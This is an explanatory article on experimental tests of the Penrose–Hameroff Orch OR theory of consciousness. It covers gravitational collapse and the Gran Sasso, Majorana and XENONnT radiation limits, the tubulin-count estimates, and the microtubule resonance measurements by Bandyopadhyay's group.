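# Experimental tests of the Penrose–Hameroff Orch OR theory of consciousness

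## What Orch OR claims and how its defenders and critics read the evidence

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff put forward in the mid-1990s. They attribute each conscious moment to a quantum event that gravity causes in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons. Most neuroscientists instead expect consciousness to arise from signalling between neurons. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) sets out the theory at length, and much of the later argument refers to it.

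### Superposition and collapse

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more configurations, such as being in two places. While the particle is isolated, its state changes smoothly and predictably, following the Schrödinger equation. A measurement yields only one configuration, with a probability given by quantum mechanics. Physicists call this change from a superposition to a single configuration collapse. The measurement problem is that the Schrödinger equation does not include collapse, and it is unclear why a measuring device, which is made of the same kinds of particles as everything else, should be able to cause it.

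Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg treated the quantum state as a tool for making predictions, and Hugh Everett proposed that every outcome happens, each in its own world. Others appeal to decoherence, the loss of observable superposition through contact with the surroundings. Hameroff and Penrose accept that decoherence happens but regard it as a practical method that doesn't explain why one outcome occurs rather than another. Penrose instead proposes objective reduction, in which collapse is a real physical event that needs no observer.

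His argument starts from general relativity. Mass curves spacetime, so a mass in a superposition of two places amounts to a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. Penrose supposes that such a combination is unstable and decays, on average, after a time

τ = ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. If the two are copies of one rigid object, E is the energy it would take to pull one copy away from the other against their gravity. The physicist Lajos Diósi had worked out a similar gravitational scheme earlier, hence the name Diósi–Penrose for the formula. Since τ is an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, any single collapse may come sooner or later.

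More mass or a wider separation makes E larger and the lifetime shorter. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years. A crystal cube ten micrometers across, displaced by the width of an atomic nucleus, would stay in superposition for seconds or perhaps minutes, and a ten-kilogram cat for far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

### From microtubules to consciousness

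A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometers wide that forms part of the cell's internal skeleton. Its wall consists of units of a protein called tubulin, usually in 13 parallel columns. Microtubules hold cells in shape, separate the chromosomes when a cell divides and serve as tracks for cargo. A neuron contains about 10⁹ tubulins. Because mature neurons do not divide, their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely.

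Hameroff proposed in the 1980s that microtubules process information, with each tubulin switching between states under the influence of its neighbors. He was also interested in microtubules because anesthetic gases settle in the water-repelling pockets of proteins, and tubulin has such pockets. They are lined with ring-shaped amino acids whose electrons spread over the whole ring. Penrose had meanwhile argued, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, that human understanding goes beyond any computation. He wanted a structure in the brain where a new kind of collapse could have an effect, and Hameroff suggested microtubules.

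The joint theory is a chain of three claims:

- Gravity causes collapse, on the timescale that the lifetime formula gives.
- Microtubules in neurons sustain superpositions long enough for this to happen.
- Consciousness depends on those collapses, so anesthetics, which abolish consciousness, should work by disturbing the quantum states in microtubules.

Decoherence threatens the theory because, in Penrose's scheme, it makes a superposition collapse too early and with a random outcome. Gravity still causes the collapse, but the superposition has become entangled with its surroundings, whose displaced mass adds to E. Hameroff and Penrose think such collapses happen everywhere in nature, each with at most a brief "proto-conscious" experience that has no content. A conscious moment requires a superposition that the brain's activity has organized (the "orchestrated" in the name) and that stays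 isolated until its own E makes it collapse.

The experiments the two sides cite bear on different parts of this chain. Searches for faint radiation, beginning with one in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy, bear on whether gravity causes collapse. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's electrical measurements on single microtubules, and later optical experiments, bear on whether microtubules hold quantum states. Some of the optical experiments also added anesthetics. The rat study in which the drug epothilone B delayed anesthesia bears on whether anesthetics act through microtubules, but it included no quantum measurements.

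Orch OR in its full form requires all three claims, so clear evidence against any one would refute it, but evidence for one gives little support to the rest of the theory. For example, an anesthetic could act on microtubules through ordinary chemistry, and a microtubule could hold a quantum state unrelated to gravity or experience. None of these experiments tests Penrose's further claim that the outcomes of collapse are non-computable, so that no algorithm could generate them.

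### The 25-millisecond example

To find out how much of the brain would have to take part in a conscious moment, Hameroff and Penrose start from the collapse time. Electrical recordings from the scalp show synchronized brain activity at around 40 cycles per second, which many researchers regard as a good correlate of consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose take one cycle, 25 milliseconds, as τ. The formula then gives

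E = ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J.

Nearly all of a protein's mass is in its atomic nuclei, so the next step is to find the self-energy of a single displaced nucleus. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that when electrons in tubulin shift by about a nanometer, nearby nuclei move by a few femtometers (10⁻¹⁵ meters), roughly the width of a nucleus. They estimate the self-energy of a carbon nucleus as Gm²/a, where G is Newton's constant, m is the nucleus's mass and a is its radius, 2.5 femtometers. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so an E of 4 × 10⁻³³ joules requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei.

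They estimate about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, which implies 20,000 nuclei per tubulin. That is around twice as many as a protein of that mass would contain if it were all carbon. A factor of two hardly matters here, and they call their figures "extremely rough".

Hameroff and Penrose then suppose that 0.1 percent of a neuron's 10⁹ tubulins take part, or 10⁶ per neuron, which gives 20,000 neurons. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, mistakenly gives the share as 0.001 percent, which would require two million neurons; the correct fraction is 0.001. Hameroff and Penrose point out that 20,000 falls within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that neuroscientists have estimated for the groups of cells behind a conscious content. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the participating share. At 1 percent the answer would be 2,000 neurons,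 and at 0.01 percent it would be 200,000.

E is also tiny, about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Jack Tuszynski and colleagues objected that so weak an effect could hardly influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose replied that E is not a force on the protein but an uncertainty in energy, which only determines how long the superposition lasts. (Their reply gives E as 10⁻²⁹ joules, a few thousand times more than their own formula yields.) This answers the objection about E's size, but they still have to explain how the selected state affects the neuron.

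Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time to keep a quantum state isolated in warm tissue. The 2014 paper also contains a second version of the theory, in which collapses take only about 10⁻⁸ seconds, so the state needs to stay isolated for much less time. In this version, the slow rhythm of consciousness is a beat frequency, which is the difference between two nearly equal, much faster frequencies. For example, oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second.

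The shorter time requires a larger E, and so more tubulin. Scaling up the 25-millisecond count gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give a figure of roughly 10⁹ neurons, one percent of the brain, which fits only if some 5 percent of each neuron's tubulin takes part, fifty times the share they assumed before. The two versions also call for different evidence, since a quantum state that survived for a microsecond would be far too brief for the original scheme but more than long enough for the later one.

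### Easily falsifiable, untestable or unfinished

Hameroff ranks Orch OR above rival theories in the title of his 2021 paper, *'Orch OR' is the most complete, and most easily falsifiable theory*. In *Orch OR*, an undated statement on his University of Arizona site, he names two results that would refute the theory: a failure to find quantum effects in microtubules, or a finding that anesthetics do not dampen those effects. He believes the theory has passed both tests.

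One of the two tests is much easier to pass than the other. Hameroff's own list of quantum-optical effects includes fluorescence, which a great many proteins show, so microtubules were almost certain to show some quantum effect. The anesthetic test is harder, at least if the dampening tracks the drugs' potency and other molecules do not produce it.

The claim that Orch OR's predictions have been confirmed rests on a list of twenty that Hameroff published in 1998. He and Penrose reviewed the list in 2014 and judged that their expectations had "fared rather well so far". By their own comments, the evidence favored six of the twenty. They set three aside as moot, all about a protein gel that was supposed to shield microtubules, and described the other eleven as unclear, untested or very hard to check. Three of the six successes rest only on measurements from Bandyopadhyay's group. A conventional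 neuroscientist could equally well accept another of the six, that direct electrical junctions between neurons synchronize them. Only one prediction on the list concerns gravitational collapse itself, and the experiments to test it were still years from a result.

Michael Wiest is the neuroscientist at Wellesley College whose laboratory ran the epothilone study. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) argues that inhaled anesthetics act at least partly on microtubules and that Orch OR specifically predicted this. He writes that under conventional theories, microtubules would most naturally matter because they help supply synapses, but he finds no support for this explanation for isoflurane, a common anesthetic gas.

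Wiest's main motive is philosophical. A conscious moment unites colors, sounds and thoughts, and he holds that only an entangled quantum state, whose parts have no complete description of their own, is a physical whole of the right kind. He also says that both gravity and non-computability can be detached from the hypothesis, and that other theories of collapse could replace Penrose's if it fails. His position is therefore broader than Orch OR, and it would survive the failure of the gravity claim, which would put Hameroff and Penrose's theory in serious trouble.

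The chemist Jeffrey Reimers and his colleagues (Reimers, McKemmish et al., 2013) argue in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* that the theory cannot yet be called falsifiable. They note that quantum computation needs a qubit, a physical unit with definite states that can enter a superposition. The 2014 paper (published online the year before) offers several candidates: electric dipoles, magnetic dipoles from electron spin, and perhaps nuclear spins. Reimers and colleagues reply that the electric dipoles are passing fluctuations in the electron cloud, not states, and that the paper doesn't explain how to build a qubit from the spins or specify which nuclei it means. They ask for an exact description of the qubit's states, a mechanism that entangles them, and a way to keep them coherent for as long as the theory requires.

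The critics accept that earlier versions of Orch OR offered a testable hypothesis, that the qubit was a change in tubulin's shape coupled to a vibration. They tested this by calculation and found that the change of shape involved an irreversible chemical reaction, so it could not serve as a qubit. Hameroff and Penrose now say that the theory needs no significant change of shape, and concede that their early illustrations were misleading on this point. They rejected the wider criticism in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014).

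The objection is strong because it applies to positive results as much as negative ones. If nobody has said which quantum state carries the computation, a laboratory that finds a quantum state in a microtubule cannot tell whether it is the relevant one. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), who set out to strengthen the theory in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, report similar gaps. They acknowledge that the entanglement of microtubules across neurons has "yet to be proven", and they found no theoretical study of how synapses, membrane voltages or calcium would do the orchestrating.

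Still, Orch OR's claim that anesthetics work through microtubules can be tested without knowing what the qubit is, so "no testable hypothesis" goes too far for the theory as a whole. In their outside review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, the philosophers Ma and Wang (2026) credit Orch OR with workable experiments and some initial support, but add that independent groups have yet to show that microtubule oscillations in an intact brain meet the theory's quantum conditions.

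Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University, considers the looseness that troubles Reimers normal for an unfinished theory. He describes Orch OR as two core ideas, that collapse is a real event connected with gravity and that consciousness depends on orchestrated collapses in microtubules. In his view, many precise theories would fit these ideas, and experiments rule some of them out. He reads the radiation data as ruling out a variant that nobody had advocated, without affecting the lifetime formula.

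This describes the theory's history better than "easily falsifiable" or "untestable" does, because Hameroff and Penrose have often replaced a part and kept the core. The theory can therefore survive many negative results. McQueen grants that Penrose's preferred variant, in which collapse is instantaneous, still lacks exact mathematics, whereas Diósi supplied an equation in which random noise drives the collapse gradually and makes charged particles radiate. The number of variants the underground detectors can rule out depends on whether every gravitational collapse has to produce such radiation.

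## Does gravity cause collapse? The Gran Sasso experiment and its successors

Whether a gravitational collapse has to produce radiation depends on what one adds to the lifetime formula, τ = ħ/E. The formula itself needs only the self-energy E, which compares the two branches of a superposition point by point. If δμ is the difference between the mass densities in the two branches, then

E = (G/2) ∬ δμ(r) δμ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

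in the convention of Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* The integral pairs every point with every other point, and pairs that lie close together count for most.

The integral diverges for point-like particles because each particle lies at zero distance from itself. E is then infinite, and any superposition, even that of a single electron, would collapse instantly. To avoid this, Diósi and Penrose both spread each particle's mass over a length R0. A smaller R0 gives a larger E and a faster collapse.

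Diósi and Penrose choose R0 differently. Diósi treats it as a constant that experiments must determine. His first version, from the late 1980s, used the size of an atomic nucleus, but McQueen recounts that critics objected in 1990 that this would make matter detectably radioactive. Penrose instead spreads a particle's mass over the range of positions in its quantum state. In a crystal, this is roughly the distance over which a nucleus jitters around its place in the lattice, which physicists know from X-ray scattering. For germanium at liquid-nitrogen temperature, R0 is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. Physicists call this the parameter-free version because it leaves nothing to adjust.

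### From a lifetime to radiation

The lifetime formula gives the average time to collapse, but not how the state changes along the way. Diósi supplied an equation for this:

dρ/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] − (G/2ħ) ∬ [M(r), [M(r′), ρ]] / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

Here ρ is the quantum state written as a matrix, H is the energy operator, M(r) is the mass density at r after smearing over R0, and [A, B] means AB − BA. The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. The second represents random noise, present everywhere and at all times, which makes a superposition of two mass distributions fade at the rate E/ħ. The lifetime formula therefore follows from the equation, but it is only part of what the equation implies.

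The noise shakes particles because quantum mechanics does not allow a particle to have a sharp position and a sharp momentum at once. Noise that keeps narrowing the position therefore keeps disturbing the momentum. The particle jitters much like a pollen grain in water, and the average of its squared momentum grows while its average momentum stays the same. Accelerating charges radiate, so in Diósi's dynamics all ordinary matter should emit a few X-rays and gamma rays.

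The shaking should also heat matter. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) calculate that with a nucleus-sized R0 of 10⁻¹⁵ meters, a gas of non-interacting particles would heat up by about 10⁻⁴ kelvin per second, which contradicts observation. Modifying the equation so that particles also lose energy could avoid this heating, but the particles would still jitter and radiate, so radiation is the more robust test.

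### The Gran Sasso measurement

A search for this radiation does not require anyone to prepare a superposition, because atoms sitting in a crystal should radiate too. Donadi and colleagues calculated the emission for photons whose wavelength is larger than a nucleus but smaller than an atom. The protons in a nucleus then radiate together as one large charge, so the 32 protons of germanium emit 32² = 1,024 times as much as a single proton. The emission rate is

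dΓ/dω = (2/3) G e² N² Nₐ / (π^(3/2) ε₀ c³ R0³ ω)

where N is the number of protons per nucleus, Nₐ the number of atoms, e the proton's charge, ε₀ the electric constant, c the speed of light and ω the photon's angular frequency. Halving R0 gives eight times as much radiation.

The detector was a germanium cylinder 8 centimeters wide and 8 long, surrounded by 62 kilograms of very pure copper inside a shield of copper and lead. It stood in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under 1.4 kilometers of rock, which cuts the flux of cosmic rays almost a millionfold. A flow of nitrogen kept out radon, a radioactive gas. The team took about 62 days of data in August 2014 and August 2015. They measured the residual radioactivity of each part of the apparatus and simulated how many counts it should cause. The simulation did not match the data well at low energies, so they used only the range from 1.0 to 3.8 megaelectronvolts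 (MeV).

In that range they recorded 576 events, against 506 that they expected from background. The 70 extra events are too few to indicate collapse, given the uncertainties in both numbers, but they leave some room for a signal. Donadi and colleagues calculate that the apparatus should have detected a/R0³ events from collapse, with a ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³. They conclude, with 95 percent probability, that R0 exceeds 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, which corresponds to at most about 114 such events. Penrose's value of 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters would have produced

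(1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³) / (5 × 10⁻¹² m)³ ≈ 144,000 events.

This number depends on how the self-energy is defined. Donadi and colleagues follow Penrose in using a self-energy 8π (about 25) times larger than the integral above. In Diósi's convention the prediction would be about 5,700 events, still ten times the number recorded, so combining Diósi's dynamics with Penrose's R0 disagrees with the data under either convention.

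### Tighter limits from Majorana and XENONnT

The Majorana Demonstrator, an array of germanium detectors at the Sanford Underground Research Facility in the United States, was looking for a rare form of radioactive decay. Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues (2022) searched its data for collapse radiation between 19 and 100 kiloelectronvolts (keV) in *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator*. They had 37.5 kilogram-years of data (detector mass multiplied by running time) and found no signal. Their best fit was 6 events, with an uncertainty of about 400. After an erratum, their limit is R0 > 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, which is 4.7 times the Gran Sasso limit, although their abstract still describes the gain as almost an order of magnitude.

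The strongest limit comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso that contains 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.16 tonne-years of data from 2021 at energies between 1 and 140 keV. At the lower energies, the radiation's wavelength is comparable to the size of an atom, so the radiation from the electrons partly cancels that from the protons. Theirs was the first such search to include this cancellation. They too found no significant excess, and concluded that R0 > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters at 95 percent confidence.

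The printed limits on R0 are not directly comparable, because Aprile and colleagues use Diósi's convention for XENONnT, while the Gran Sasso and Majorana papers use Penrose's. The radiation varies as 1/R0³, so converting a limit from Penrose's convention to Diósi's means dividing it by the cube root of 8π, about 2.9. Curceanu and colleagues convert the Majorana limit but not the Gran Sasso one, and so report that XENONnT improved on Gran Sasso by a factor of 8.3. But Arnquist and colleagues took Majorana's rate formula from the Gran Sasso paper, so both limits need the same conversion, which makes the improvement a factor of about 24.

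| Search | Photon energies | Limit on R0 as printed (10⁻¹⁰ m) | In Diósi's convention (10⁻¹⁰ m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso germanium (Donadi and colleagues) | 1.0–3.8 MeV | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Majorana (Arnquist and colleagues) | 19–100 keV | 2.54 | 0.87 |
| XENONnT (Aprile and colleagues) | 1–140 keV | 4.5 | 4.5 |

All three limits lie above Penrose's 0.05. Diósi can still choose a larger R0, but if it is too large, collapse becomes too slow to explain why nobody sees everyday objects in two places. Aprile and colleagues cite an upper limit of about 10⁻⁷ meters, based on requiring collapse within 0.01 seconds, roughly the time resolution of the human eye, for objects about 10 micrometers across. The values of R0 still allowed in Diósi's dynamics therefore span a factor of about 200.

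### How much tubulin a slower collapse needs

In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Catalina Curceanu and two colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR. A larger R0 makes E smaller for the same displacement, so more tubulin must take part for collapse to happen within 25 milliseconds. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports their results for two displacements.

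If each nucleus moves by about its own width, as Hameroff and Penrose assume, a conscious moment needs about 10²³ tubulins. A brain contains about 10²⁰. (McQueen gives the group's figure as 4 × 10²³.) The increase from the original 2 × 10¹⁰ follows roughly from the cube of the rise in R0. Hameroff and Penrose used the radius of a carbon nucleus, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters, both for the displacement and for the width of the mass. When the width is much larger than the displacement d, the two branches overlap almost completely, and E falls from about Gm²/d to about Gm²d²/R0³. The number of tubulins therefore rises by

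(0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵)³ ≈ 10¹³,

to about 2 × 10²³. With the converted limit of 0.18 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters it would be about 10²², still far too many, and the XENONnT limit pushes it higher again.

Allowing a longer conscious moment doesn't help Orch OR much, because with McQueen's figure, a collapse involving every tubulin in the brain would take about 100 seconds. The faster version of the theory, with collapses in 10⁻⁸ seconds, has a bigger problem because it needs 2.5 million times as much tubulin as the 25-millisecond version.

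If each tubulin instead moves by about its own width, 3 nanometers, Derakhshani's group finds that 10¹² tubulins are enough. A rough check gives a similar number. For a tubulin mass of 1.8 × 10⁻²² kilograms, Gm²/a is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ joules per tubulin, so reaching 4 × 10⁻³³ joules takes about 6 × 10¹² tubulins. In this case E depends mainly on the mass and size of the whole protein, so tighter limits on R0 would hardly change the count.

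The group objects to this scenario because the brain would have to keep too much mass in superposition for too long. Physics World gives the mass as 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, but that cannot be right, because 10¹² tubulins weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms, a million times more. The correct mass strengthens the objection, which does not depend on the radiation search. The scenario also differs from Hameroff and Penrose's, which relies on nuclear shifts about a million times smaller.

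The nuclear count does depend on the radiation search. If collapse produces no radiation, the detectors put no limit on R0, and Hameroff and Penrose can keep using the nuclear radius. They would then have to explain why they do not use Penrose's own rule, which spreads the mass over the distance the nucleus jitters. If this jitter were as small in a protein as in cold germanium, the scaling above would give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ tubulins, slightly more than the whole brain contains. This difficulty for the 25-millisecond example does not depend on Diósi's noise.

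### Whether Penrose's collapse has to radiate

McQueen's reply that nobody had advocated the refuted variant is correct about the dynamics, but the theory's proponents made the confusion easy. In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose adopted what they called the Diósi–Penrose scheme, and *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper that builds on Orch OR, still describes the theory as assuming it. That paper uses the term to mean the lifetime formula, without Diósi's noise.

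Donadi and colleagues link Penrose's proposal to the radiation through his assumption that collapse is random, like radioactive decay. They note that he used this assumption explicitly in a 2019 paper with Richard Howl and Ivette Fuentes. By combining it with the lifetime formula, they derive an equation equivalent to Diósi's, which predicts the radiation.

The derivation applies the lifetime formula more widely than Penrose does. *Gravitationally-induced wave function collapse time for molecules*, a 2024 study, sets out his argument for a superposition of two stationary states, each of which would persist on its own. Getting Diósi's equation requires applying the same decay rate at every moment to every small spread in position, including that of a nucleus at rest in a crystal. This is a natural extension, and a physicist who rejects it should offer an alternative, but it is an extra assumption.

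Penrose instead proposes that collapse acts retroactively. As McQueen describes it, when a spread-out particle collapses into a small region, the collapse makes it true that the particle was there all along. The particle is not suddenly squeezed into the region, so it receives no kick that would make it radiate. Derakhshani's group considers the lack of a general mathematical model a weak point of Orch OR. McQueen replies that the precise models were built from existing concepts, which led to unwanted radiation and conflict with relativity, so Penrose may reasonably wait for better concepts.

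That is a fair reason to keep working on the idea, but not to believe it, because without equations nobody can calculate what retroactive collapse would do in a detector. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls Diósi's model refuted and Penrose's still plausible. This is too harsh on Diósi's model, whose dynamics survives with a larger R0, and it omits that Penrose's version remains unrefuted partly because it makes no prediction about radiation.

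McQueen also suggests that Orch OR could use the dynamics of another collapse model, such as continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), if gravity somehow influences the noise. XENONnT has since made this harder by excluding the values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber originally proposed in 1986 for CSL's two adjustable constants.

The XENONnT result depends on the assumption that the noise is white, meaning equally strong at all frequencies. Noise that fades above some cutoff frequency could still cause collapse while producing far fewer X-rays. Arnquist and colleagues note that theorists commonly place this cutoff at 10¹¹ to 10¹² hertz, less than a millionth of the frequencies they searched. Diósi himself has proposed a variant that restores the conservation of energy by letting collapse drag spacetime along with it.

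Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2026), in *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, remove the noise and use a deterministic equation in which a particle's own gravity acts on its quantum state. A minimum length from string theory keeps the self-energy finite. They argue that the Gran Sasso limit does not apply to their model. Their collapse time is inversely proportional to the mass, whereas Penrose's is inversely proportional to the mass squared for an object of fixed size and displacement. Proponents of Orch OR could not adopt this model without recalculating how much tubulin a conscious moment needs.

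### Heavy superpositions

A direct test would put a fairly heavy object into a superposition of two places and see whether the superposition lasts longer than ħ/E. This would test Penrose's claim whether or not collapse produces radiation. Penrose proposed such an experiment with William Marshall, Christoph Simon and Dirk Bouwmeester in 2003, using a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. Donadi and colleagues calculate that the mirror's superposition should last 2 to 13 milliseconds. The experimenters would have to suppress heat and other disturbances enough to keep ordinary decoherence from destroying the superposition first.

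Existing experiments each fall short in mass, separation or duration. Physicists have separated the branches of a rubidium atom's state by half a meter, but the atom is far too light. Large molecules of about 10⁻²³ kilograms have reached separations of hundreds of nanometers, which is still not enough. Vibrations in diamond have involved about 10¹⁶ atoms, with roughly the mass of 10¹² tubulins, but moved them by only 10⁻¹¹ meters and lasted about 10⁻¹² seconds. Orch OR's 25 milliseconds is about 25 billion times longer.

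### What the experimenters now consider ruled out

Public accounts of the Gran Sasso work often claimed more than the data supported. The Foundational Questions Institute, which helped fund it, titled its 2022 press release *Collapsing a leading theory for the quantum origin of consciousness*, although the text explains that Penrose's original model predicts no radiation and so is not ruled out. The scientific paper added to the confusion, because its abstract says the result rules out the "natural parameter-free version" of the Diósi–Penrose model, while its closing discussion says that Penrose's proposal, "in the present formulation, is ruled out".

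Curceanu and colleagues, four of whom worked on the 2021 paper or the XENONnT analysis, now describe more carefully what the experiments excluded. They write that the Gran Sasso experiment excluded Diósi's dynamics with R0 equal to the jitter of nuclei in germanium, and that later searches extended the exclusion to every R0 below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. Diósi's dynamics with a larger R0 remains possible, as do versions with other kinds of noise. They say the lifetime formula by itself "was not tested at all". They present this as a clarification that does not weaken the original conclusion, but it withdraws the broader statement about Penrose's proposal.

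Anyone who wants to rescue gravitational collapse by proposing a different kind of noise has to specify how the noise varies with frequency, then check the theory against other experiments, including measurements of heating and of tiny forces. A new dynamics for Penrose's lifetime formula also has to give numerical predictions.

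## Do microtubules hold quantum states? Resonance and optical measurements

Even if gravity causes collapse, Orch OR needs a superposition that stays isolated inside a microtubule until gravity collapses it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy any such superposition within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski redid the calculation in 2002 with different assumptions and got 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) recounts that Tegmark had used point charges instead of dipoles and had treated the water around the protein as ordinary bulk water.

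Both figures fall short of the 25 milliseconds in the original theory, Tegmark's by a factor of 250 billion and the top of Hagan's range by a factor of 250. Hagan's times are easily long enough for the later version, with collapses in 10⁻⁸ seconds, but Tegmark's is still too short.

Echternach, an independent researcher who wants the question tested, offers a figure in between. Water in mineral channels 1.5 nanometers high screens electric fields about 14 times as well as bulk water. If decoherence slows with the square of the screening, Tegmark's time becomes

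10⁻¹³ s × (1,030/74)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ s.

This assumes that water next to tubulin behaves like water in a flat mineral channel, which nobody has shown, and it covers only one source of decoherence. The result is still 500 times too short for the fast version.

Reimers and colleagues point out that observed decoherence times for quantum processes involving electron motion usually lie between 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Hameroff and Penrose had hoped that a mechanism the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed in 1968 would sustain coherence for longer. Fröhlich suggested that dipoles in a regular lattice, if supplied with enough energy, would gather into a common oscillation. Reimers's group modelled this and found that the resulting state would be extremely incoherent. Even its classical effects would become significant only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin.

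### Bandyopadhyay's electrical measurements

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, then at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, set out to measure single microtubules directly. They assembled microtubules from purchased pig-brain tubulin and stabilized them with paclitaxel. They then placed the microtubules on a silicon chip and laid four gold electrodes, each 200 nanometers wide, across one of them. The outer two electrodes carried a current and the inner two measured the voltage, which kept the resistance of the contacts out of the result.

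In *Multi-level memory-switching properties of a single brain microtubule*, Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) reported on more than 100 such devices, built over four years. As they swept the voltage up and down, the conductance jumped at certain thresholds and then kept its new value. They wrote ten different states into a microtubule with small voltage pulses and read them back. They estimated from the precision of their current readings that it could hold 500. They attributed the switching to tubulin dipoles that tilt under the voltage, but acknowledged that their evidence for this was incomplete. Such a device is a classical memory, and they did not test whether it could be in two states at once.

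The resonances come from a companion paper, Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), *Atomic water channel controlling remarkable properties of a single brain microtubule*. The group applied alternating current at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 20 gigahertz and looked for those at which the microtubule suddenly conducted better. They repeated the measurement with three different circuits and kept the eight peaks common to all three, at 12, 20, 22, 30, 101, 113, 185 and 204 megahertz.

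The peaks disappeared when the group removed the water from the microtubule's hollow core, and they concluded that the water controls the resonance. But their electron microscope images show that microtubules without the water had ruptured, so structural damage could also explain the missing peaks. They left the study of coherence to future work.

In 2020 the group reported a pattern that repeats across scales. Saxena, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Fractal, Scale Free Electromagnetic Resonance of a Single Brain Extracted Microtubule Nanowire*, applied two alternating signals at right angles to tubulin, to microtubules and to cultured rat neurons. In each they found three bands of resonance, with three smaller bands inside each one:

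| Sample | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 50 Hz–2.5 kHz | 2.5–250 kHz | 1–30 MHz |
| Microtubule | 10–300 kHz | 10–230 MHz | 1–20 GHz |
| Tubulin | 30–450 MHz | 1–250 GHz | 20–350 THz |

Saxena and colleagues write that this "triplet of triplet" pattern is not exclusive to tubulin and microtubules, and that other groupings, such as pairs or sets of five, can occur.

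### Why a resonance can be classical

A resonant system responds strongly at certain frequencies. Wine glasses and radio tuners do this, and classical physics describes them completely. Saxena and colleagues modelled their samples with Maxwell's equations, the classical theory of electromagnetism.

The word "coherent" causes some of the confusion. In classical physics it describes oscillations that stay in step, while quantum coherence is a fixed phase relation between the branches of a superposition. Sahu and colleagues describe tubulins as "coherently vibrating" because they saw the same vibrational frequencies all along a microtubule. Saxena and colleagues call the phase of the transmitted signal "quantized" because it shifted in multiples of 45 degrees. Classical oscillators can also share the same frequencies and shift phase in fixed steps.

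Heat is another reason to expect classical behavior at these frequencies. At 100 megahertz and room temperature, the thermal energy of one oscillation equals about 60,000 quanta, so random thermal motion would normally overwhelm any quantum effect. Heat is less of a problem for the terahertz oscillations that Hameroff now considers the basis of the theory, but the four-electrode devices did not measure those.

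Hameroff and Penrose nevertheless treat the resonances as evidence of quantum coherence, and cite the group's work for coherence lasting up to about 100 microseconds. Neither 2013 paper reports a coherence time, but a ringing time can be calculated from the sharpness of a resonance. An oscillation at frequency f with quality factor Q (a measure of sharpness) rings for about Q/(πf) after the driving signal stops. Saxena and colleagues report Q values of up to 300 in the megahertz band and 3 to 5 in the kilohertz band, which give ringing times of about 1 microsecond at 100 megahertz and 100 to 160 microseconds at 10 kilohertz. These times measure how long energy stays in the oscillation. They are not evidence of superposition, because an ordinary object such as a bell can ring for seconds without being in one.

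In *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, Hameroff (2022) also cites Bandyopadhyay's group when he calls microtubules "ballistic" conductors at their resonant frequencies, meaning electrons pass through them without collisions. Yet when other laboratories' data seem to imply that electrons travel along a wet microtubule without collisions, Saxena and colleagues dismiss this as "non-physical".

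To demonstrate a superposition, an experimenter would have to show interference. This means preparing a state with two branches, changing the phase between them by a known amount, and showing that the outcomes vary with that phase in a way no mixture of definite states could reproduce. The experimenter could then measure the decoherence time by repeating this with longer and longer delays.

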